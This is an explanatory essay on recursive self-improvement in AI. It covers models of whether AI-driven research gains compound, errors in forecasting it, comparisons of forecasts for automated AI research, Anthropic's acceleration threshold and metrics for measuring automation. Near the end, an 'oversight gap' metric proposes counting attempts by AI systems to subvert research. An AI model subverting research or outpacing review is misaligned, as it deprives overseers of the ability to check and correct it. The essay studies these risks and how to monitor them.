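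A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. If code already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. The rate of improvement might be rising steeply just before the code reaches that limit. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than others.

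Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. The core loop requires only the capabilities that help find better algorithms, and these may have little to do with running a hospital or negotiating a contract. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at optimising code, and perhaps at much of mathematics, while its usefulness in the wider economy rose at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. The acceleration might not stay narrow, since a system very good at improving algorithms could discover one that learns messy practical tasks from far fewer examples. But even a narrow acceleration would fully satisfy the third criterion, because the ability to improve AI would be growing faster and faster.

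### 15 per cent needed, 9 per cent observed

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, and ask how much each additional point must raise research productivity to sustain the loop.

Three estimates go into the threshold:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year.
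2. Research effort, which combines staff and computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year.
3. Making algorithms three times as efficient adds about seven points to the index, if it does as much for capability as three times the training compute.

In the past, laboratories tripled their research effort each year and gained about seven points a year from better algorithms. If they stopped adding staff and chips, progress could continue at the same rate only if those seven points tripled research effort by themselves. Each point would have to add roughly 15 per cent. With compounding the figure is nearer 17, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. Progress would accelerate if each point added more than this threshold. By this reckoning, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent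 more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the survey in which Anthropic's staff said they were four times as productive as they would be without AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit to engineers, and Opus 4.8 is 16 points above it. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. At that rate, the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs.

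The 9 per cent is an indirect estimate, and it is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say that the staff very likely overestimated their productivity. Making people four times as productive also wouldn't quadruple research effort, because much of that effort is computing power. In addition, the survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points extend to Opus 4.8.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. That is surely right, but it doesn't show how fast the figure is rising.

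The threshold is just as uncertain. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Another estimate puts the gain from all stages of development at tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and even 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean that each unit of effort produces less, which raises the threshold.

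In a research note for METR, two of the paper's contributors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation gives some reason to think the loop wasn't yet sustaining itself in mid-2026, but plausible changes to a single input reverse that conclusion.

### Gains that get lost or arrive late

An improvement in AI does nothing for the next round if it never gets into the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this into a model of the whole research process, people included. The key quantity is a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

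$$R = \frac{\text{share that survives} \times \text{gain in research productivity}}{\text{increase in difficulty}}$$

For example, a slightly better model could make research 6 per cent more productive. If half of that gain is lost, perhaps because nobody has time to test the model's ideas, 3 per cent remains. If the same improvement has also used up easy ideas and made research 2 per cent harder, $R$ is 3/2, or 1.5, and the gain leads to a larger one. If only a quarter of the 6 per cent survives, $R$ is 0.75 and the effect dies away. Apart from the delay, the threshold at $R = 1$ is much the same as the one at $E = 1$.

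Closing the loop and removing humans matter only as far as they change the share of the gain that survives, and they could raise or lower it. Most of the gain could survive in a laboratory where people test and adopt the AI's ideas efficiently, while little would survive in one where agents work alone but most of their results fail in the final model.

The delay before a gain returns doesn't affect whether $R$ is above one, but it limits how fast the effects can grow. With $R = 1.5$ and a delay of six months, an extra gain can't double in less than about ten months, however many researchers or chips the laboratory adds. More chips and staff can speed up progress without changing $R$, so fast progress doesn't show that $R$ is above one. When $R$ first passes one, the acceleration may be too slight to notice.

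Burtsev also assumes that each approach to AI has a ceiling, and that research gets much harder near it. $R$ then falls below one again, and the acceleration ends unless somebody finds a new approach.

Burtsev's simulations show that feedback can matter a great deal without reaching the threshold. He placed human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superhuman AI 80 per cent of the way. Without feedback, they arrive after 24 and 96 years. Weak feedback, with $R$ always below one, brings human-level AI forward by less than 3 years but superhuman AI by about 22. In the strongest case, the gap between them shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. He chose these values to illustrate the possibilities, not to make a forecast, because nobody has measured the quantities in the fraction.

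The model also applies to groups of laboratories, which borrow one another's ideas. Suppose that each unit of gain in one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units in the same laboratory and 0.4 in the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair could, because a unit of gain in both leads to 1.1 units (0.7 + 0.4) in each. The "self" that improves might then be the AI industry, even if no single company meets the criterion.

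### Lambert's friction

Lambert's Interconnects post, which sets three conditions for RSI, also proposes "lossy self-improvement" as a better name for what is happening. He expects models to become central to building models, but with gains lost throughout the process. The more agents and computing power a laboratory adds, the more the agents repeat one another's work.

Some of the gain is lost because agents are best at improving a single score, such as a model's error in predicting text. A lower error doesn't necessarily make the model more useful. According to Lambert, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the final stages of training is in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which is hard to measure with one score.

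Agents are also hard to use in large numbers. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once, and some people can use thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, especially since copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. And people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips.

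These are sensible observations from someone who trains models, but Lambert doesn't estimate how large any of the losses are. The main figure in the argument comes from a study that found patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. That suggests ideas get harder to find, which people who expect an explosion also accept. The dispute is about whether AI researchers would become more numerous or more capable quickly enough to make up for it.

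Lambert's prediction that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is also hard to test without choosing a scale. If algorithms add the same number of points to the Epoch index every year, their contribution is a straight line on that scale, but their efficiency, $A$, is growing exponentially.

### Eth and Davidson's doublings

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate diminishing returns. They start from the point where AI can do all of the research and assume that the amount of hardware never grows again.

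In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead needs only 50 per cent more papers than the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over one. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last.

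They summarise this in a number $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If $r$ is above one, progress accelerates. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, then $E = 2 - 1/r$, so an $r$ of 2 corresponds to $E = 1.5$, the case in the table that becomes infinite.

Researchers can estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson use come from Epoch AI.

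| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4, very roughly |

None of these directly measures the return on making language models better at AI research, which is the figure they need. After allowing for gains that efficiency figures miss, such as new abilities, they put $r$ at about 1 to 4. But researchers made all of this progress with growing computing power for experiments. For fixed hardware, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, with the threshold near the middle, and give a 30 to 60 per cent chance of an explosion.

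The return on research in the 15 per cent calculation is the same kind of quantity as $r$, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to one. Their loop falls short because models don't yet add enough to research effort. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, AI does all of the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the number of researchers and removes that shortfall. The two papers are compatible because feedback could be too weak now but strong enough once AI can do all of the research.

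Eth and Davidson discuss two of the main obstacles. Fixed hardware limits the number of experiments, but more efficient software reduces the computing power each one needs, and AI researchers could plan experiments better or learn more from small ones. Training new models takes time, but laboratories could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten it. If the first training run took two months and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into twenty months. Ord's objection applies here, because training time would presumably reach a minimum. A minimum rules out infinite progress but still allows very fast progress for a while.

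Progress that eventually fizzles could still be fast at first. With $r = 0.7$ and a first doubling in one month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better in under a year, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

The newest estimate again puts the threshold close to the middle. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that treating AI labour as a single quantity implies that enough first-year students could outdo a leading researcher. In his model, AI has to become able to do more research tasks and to do them with less computing power. If AI needs little computing power but can do only some tasks, the tasks left to people slow the research. If it can do nearly everything but needs a lot of computing power, a fixed stock of chips can't run enough of it.

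Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each requirement, and both must exceed one. The return for the range of tasks is 3.45, but this figure depends on converting the length of software tasks that AI can complete into a share of all AI research. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which are among the strongest reasons for doubt.

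The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Lambert could therefore be right about the outcome, but the available numbers don't justify much confidence either way.

### Measuring a trend

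Of the three criteria, compounding is most closely tied to how fast AI will improve. Predicting how capable AI will be in three years requires knowing how strong the feedback is, which the other two criteria don't measure.

Compounding is also the hardest criterion to check. An inspector could look at who approves the changes to find out whether a loop is closed, but researchers have to compare several generations of models to find out whether gains compound. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration. It recommends tracking the size of the gains and the time and resources that each generation takes. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed rests on one comparison between two periods, and Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout.

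Laboratories could publish much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

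Better data would help, but it couldn't remove the delay. At time 0.5 in the table, a quarter of the way to the infinite result, the three values of $A$ are 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and current measurements of algorithmic progress are much too rough to tell them apart. By time 1.5 the values are 3, 4.5 and 16, which are easy to tell apart, but three quarters of the time before the infinite result has passed.

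## How does loose use of the term distort forecasts?

Nobody can yet measure how AI progress compounds well enough to predict whether it will run away, so forecasts rest on early figures and a lot of argument. Both the figures and the arguments are easy to misread when "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can mean either a coding assistant that helps with the next model or an AI that builds the next model alone.

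### When the meaning changes halfway through

One mistake is to reason that recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun, that RSI leads to an intelligence explosion, and that an intelligence explosion has therefore begun. The first premise is plausible if RSI means AI helping with AI research, but the second is plausible only if RSI means something much stronger, such as AI doing the research with powerful feedback. The conclusion follows only if RSI has the same meaning in both premises.

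Axios used the term in the weak sense a month before Anthropic warned that "full recursive self-improvement" might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. A reader who remembered the Axios story and skimmed coverage of the warning could easily think that the dangerous process was already running.

To get from the weak sense to the strong one, a forecaster needs a further premise about how strong the feedback is. Cotra supplies one in the subtitle of her November post, where she says superintelligence could be less than a year away "if acceleration compounds". Mowshowitz also goes from a doubled pace of progress to "full RSI" within a year, but he calls this a naive extrapolation and adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Their conclusions may be mistaken, but they don't depend on a change of meaning. The forecasts become distorted when someone repeats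 the conclusions without the conditions.

The opposite mistake is to argue that RSI has always been happening and has never led to an explosion, so it never will. Karpathy and Chollet both rely on this history, although Chollet has other arguments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes observers who see AI research tools as a mundane change, like digital spreadsheets replacing paper.

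It may be fair to call tools like spreadsheets recursive self-improvement, but their failure to cause an explosion is weak evidence about what happens later. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories. On the first, loops of this kind always fizzle. On the second, they fizzle while people do much of the work and explode once AI does nearly all of it. Both theories predict that spreadsheets wouldn't cause an explosion, so the odds stay even. Only a case where AI does nearly all of the work could distinguish the theories, and there hasn't been one.

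The weak and strong senses of RSI are connected, because AI that speeds up research now could bring forward the day when AI does the research alone. The size of this effect can shift a forecast by years. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, moved its prediction for fully automated coding three to five years later in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) update, largely because it had come to expect smaller speedups along the way. Evidence of weak RSI is therefore relevant to predicting when strong RSI will arrive, but forecasters have to estimate how much it should change the date.

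### Counting AI's help twice

Suppose that a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, and researchers find that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.3. If AI was helping that much all along, the 14 points already include its help, and multiplying them by 1.3 to forecast about 18 points for next year would count that help twice. The 1.3 applies to the rate without AI, which would have been 14/1.3, or about 10.8 points a year.

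A higher forecast makes sense if AI will speed up progress more in future than it did on average over the period. For example, if the speedup grew steadily from none to 1.3 times, it averaged about 1.15 times. Progress would then have been about 12.2 points a year without AI, and would be about 15.8 with today's level of help. Reaching 18 points a year would require a speedup of about 1.5 times.

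The same mistake is easy to make with METR's figures for Anthropic. As Bot Mutiny explains, scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before amount to roughly two years of past progress in one year. METR's guess about AI's share implies that Anthropic progresses about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. The recent pace already includes that speedup, so anyone who multiplies it by 1.7 counts AI's contribution twice and will predict more than three years of progress in the next twelve months, even if AI gets no better at research.

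Loose use of the term encourages forecasters to count AI's contribution twice. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the weak sense, where AI helps people develop AI, has been part of the trend for as long as AI has been helping. Forecasters who think of RSI as something that will start in the future may add its effects to a trend that already includes them.

### Mistaking faster staff for faster progress

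In their November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also warn against confusing AI that makes employees 1.7 times as productive with AI that makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is a much bigger deal.

Cotra's simplest assumptions, with equal weights for computing power and algorithms and for labour and experiments, show how much bigger. With a staff uplift of $u$, they give

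$$\text{speed of progress} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{u}}{2}.$$

With a staff uplift of $u = 1.7$, progress is only about 1.15 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, staff would need an uplift of about 5.8, and more once ideas get harder to find. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring would make progress only 1.5 times as fast.

Even "uplift" is easy to misread. A tenfold uplift doesn't mean that each researcher has become a team of ten, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup through hiring, however many people it added.

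Confusing these measures can shift a forecast by more than a year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) introduced a method that tracks how many times faster software engineers work with AI, called the uplift. They subtract one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the engineers. Someone who puts today's uplift at 1.5 starts from 0.5, while someone who puts it at 4 starts from 3, six times as high. If the figure doubled every six months (a rate made up for this example), the higher starting point would bring the forecast forward by about 15 months.

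### Clark's 60 per cent

Forecasts about RSI should be compared by the event each forecaster has in mind, since they often look comparable just because they share a few words and a date.

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He defines this as an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. His figure for 2027 was 30 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He didn't expect it in 2026, but thought that within a year or two somebody might show a model training its successor from start to finish, at least with less advanced models.

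The forecast relies mainly on trends in public tests. On SWE-bench, the best score rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. On another test, which asks AI to reproduce the results of published papers, scores rose from 21.5 to 95.5 per cent in 15 months. Results were weaker on a task closer to building a successor, in which AI systems try to improve small models that have had only basic training. The best scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions of the same models finished by AI companies' staff.

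Clark concluded from this that AI could already automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it was unclear how much AI research it could automate. The 60 per cent therefore depends heavily on Clark's belief that most progress in AI comes from engineering and persistence, with few radical new ideas. Someone who accepted every score but thought new ideas mattered more would give a lower figure.

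A forecast this specific quickly loses its meaning when summarised. Patrika's *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026), a Hindi news article from October, attributes to Clark the view that AI could improve itself by 2027. This might reflect a newer forecast or the earlier 30 per cent forecast. Either way, "could" gives no probability, and "improve itself" also describes what EURISKO was doing in the early 1980s.

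### The AI Futures Project's 2027

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project publish regular forecasts of when AI will reach certain levels of ability. Their November update is about a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has one when it would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

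The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The group then tried several other methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives a date in the second half of 2027, while extrapolating the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. Among runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

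Most of these methods use the same few numbers from Anthropic and METR, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4, the figure METR found when it included other developers' models, and AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. The analysis was also published quickly, with a warning that its modelling might contain errors, though none were expected to change the main conclusions.

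| Event | What has to be true | Forecast made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-human-involved AI R&D | An AI could plausibly build its successor alone | May 2026 | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Automated Coder | A leading company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best people without AI | November 2026 | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
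| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |

### Which forecasts can be compared

The "Automated Coder" row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's November forecast of 2027 is for a harder event, since replacing researchers takes more than replacing programmers. The gap of about a year between the two dates therefore understates how much the group's views changed. The fair comparison is with Kokotajlo's August forecast, which is for the same event.

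Clark's forecast and the November update can also be compared, up to a point. AI researchers that could outdo the best people in the world while working alone could surely build a successor, so Clark's event should come no later than a Superhuman AI Researcher. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely by the end of 2027, Clark's event must be at least as likely by then. Clark had put it at 30 per cent, so the disagreement looks real.

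Two differences may account for some of the gap. Clark wrote six months before METR published its assessment, and might well give a higher figure now. The November forecast also applies only if nobody slows AI development substantially, while Clark's 60 per cent has no such condition. If the chance without a slowdown were 60 per cent, a one-in-five chance of a slowdown that prevented the event would lower the overall chance to 48 per cent.

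"Top-Expert-Dominating AI" describes what AI can do across the economy, no matter how people or machines built it, so it isn't a form of RSI.

The November update's title adds to the confusion. It says "the intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 "after all", but the main forecast is for an AI researcher, which the authors expect to help bring about an explosion. They also write about using such a researcher "to do" recursive self-improvement (RSI), so RSI in their sense would come after the event they forecast. By Favaro and Clark's definition, the same AI would already count as RSI.

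"After all" also refers back to the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), whose date readers have often misunderstood. When the group published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. If someone gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 12 per cent to 2029, 10 per cent to 2030 and the rest to later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2030.

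### Could anyone tell that it had happened?

A forecasting question also needs a rule for deciding the answer, and "Will recursive self-improvement begin before 2028?" doesn't have one. Under Willison's definition, the answer is already yes. Under Lambert's, judges would need to compare several generations of models, and under Favaro and Clark's, they would need to know what an AI could do without human involvement.

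Even the better-defined events in the table are difficult to judge, because companies are unlikely to dismiss their researchers just to test whether AI can replace them. The phrase "could plausibly" in Clark's definition is also open to interpretation. A forecasting competition would have to appoint a panel of judges, and the result might depend as much on who was chosen as on what happened in the laboratories.

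Company goals have the same weakness. OpenAI said it wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The September date has passed, but whether OpenAI met the goal depends on what an intern has to be able to do.

Clark's smaller prediction, that a model would train its successor from start to finish, is easier to check. A laboratory could publish both models and a full record of the work, and outsiders could check the record for human decisions. The forecast question would still need to specify how capable the first model had to be and how much better its successor had to be, because otherwise a toy model that trained another toy model could count.

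### Why the experts at CSET's workshop disagreed

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss AI R&D automation. The account by Toner and colleagues, published in January 2026, uses that term broadly, for any use of AI that speeds up AI research. The participants agreed that leading companies were already using AI this way. Those with strong views about what would come next mostly expected either fast progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off with AI still behind people in some important areas.

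They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- Explosion: AI does more and more of the research, and the boost over people working without it grows from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- Fizzle: AI's share of the work keeps growing, but each round of research produces too little improvement to drive the next.
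- Amdahl's law: AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do limit everything else.
- Expanding pie: whenever AI takes over a task, people find that progress now needs some new contribution that AI can't make. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

More evidence didn't necessarily help, because people on each side could readily explain anything that seemed to count against their view. At the time, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. When AI automated more tasks, one side saw a self-reinforcing process. The other replied that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so AI was only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

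METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed fits at least three of the four pictures. The doubling could be the start of an explosion. It could also reflect Amdahl's law, since making half of the work instantaneous would double the speed. Or people could be finding new things to do as fast as AI takes over the old ones. Some forecasters changed their dates a great deal because of the estimate, but a committed sceptic could accept it without changing their mind.

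A sceptic could make the dispute easier to settle by stating in advance how much of the work AI can take over. If the limit is half, progress should become at most about twice as fast. A fourfold speedup would mean that AI had taken over at least three quarters of the work, and the sceptic would have been wrong. Without a stated limit, almost any speed is compatible with the belief that a bottleneck is coming.

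The participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly data or slow trial and error in each new field. The second group could accept the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast for AI researchers and still reject its forecast for AI that beats experts at nearly everything.

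### Anthropic's threshold

One way to avoid arguing about the label is to replace it with a measurement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous levels of capability, has a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if two things are true:

1. It observes or expects overall capability to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
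2. AI doing research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This definition avoids several of the mistakes above. It measures the speed of AI progress rather than staff output, and it prevents double counting by comparing that speed with a period before AI was much help. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether the loop is closed or whether the laboratory still needs its people.

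Defining the threshold with a number hasn't ended the argument, however. Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

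Some of this disagreement comes from measurement. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that, with one indicator at 1.97, "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers of Anthropic's August report than "less than two". That seems right, because no current method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress averaged 10 points a year over METR's period but had once held at 12, METR would report a doubling at 20 points a year, while the policy would require 24. The policy's second condition requires only that AI be a "plausible" cause, so even METR's uncertain guess about AI's share is probably enough to meet it.

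These disputes are still better than one about the meaning of RSI. More data or a clearer definition of the baseline could resolve them, and the people involved know roughly how far apart they are.

### Measuring automation in several ways

A single threshold also leaves out much, including whether people can keep up with what the AI is doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics to be used together. Some track how much of the work AI does, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how often AI is involved in high-stakes decisions. Others track whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research.

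Another proposed measure is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen this gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow it by helping with the reviewing. To track the gap, a company might check past reviews to see how many AI errors people missed, count attempts by AI systems to subvert the research, and keep a list of what its systems may do without asking.

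No metric is reliable by itself. The share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than wages should rise as AI replaces people, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. If researchers' hours also shifted from writing code to checking it, automation would be a more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI making more of the important decisions while people find more defects in its work, which would be a warning sign.

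The CSET workshop suggested other things to watch, including how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments and the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. Evidence that people kept having to take on new kinds of work as AI took over the old would support the expanding-pie view. Toner and colleagues note that figures on how companies use AI lag behind events, while benchmarks can give earlier warning, because AI can usually do a task before companies rely on it to do so.

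Companies have commercial reasons to keep most of these numbers private, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide a single laboratory pulling far ahead, which is the most important case to notice.

### An early label or a late one

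A serious argument for using RSI loosely is that a strict label might apply only when it is too late to do much about it. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Full automation requires the top rungs, but there may be little data on those until shortly before it arrives. In early 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two.

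In less than three months, the most bullish author of the AI Futures Project's update went from giving the event even odds of happening before 2029 to thinking it would probably happen in 2027. A government that had planned to act once researchers agreed that strict RSI was near would have lost more than a year of expected preparation time. Calling the early stages RSI at least lets people know that today's coding assistants and future automated laboratories may be parts of one process.

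A label that applies too early can't serve as a warning. If "recursive self-improvement" covers something as old as compilers, hearing that a laboratory is doing it gives nobody a reason to act. A separately named early threshold, such as Anthropic's, gives advance notice without implying that the later stage has begun.

A less charitable view is that companies benefit from the term's vagueness. A company could tell investors that its AI is improving itself and assure regulators that true self-improvement is still far away, and both statements could be accurate. The idea has commercial appeal. Clark names two start-ups, Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil, founded to build AI that does AI research.

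The public record doesn't show that companies keep the term vague on purpose, and Anthropic's behaviour only partly fits that accusation. In its June essay, Anthropic defined the term strictly, said that RSI hadn't happened, and called its own most striking productivity figure an overstatement. Commercial incentives don't always favour exaggeration either. A company that has promised to take precautions at a twofold speedup has a reason to report a figure just below that.
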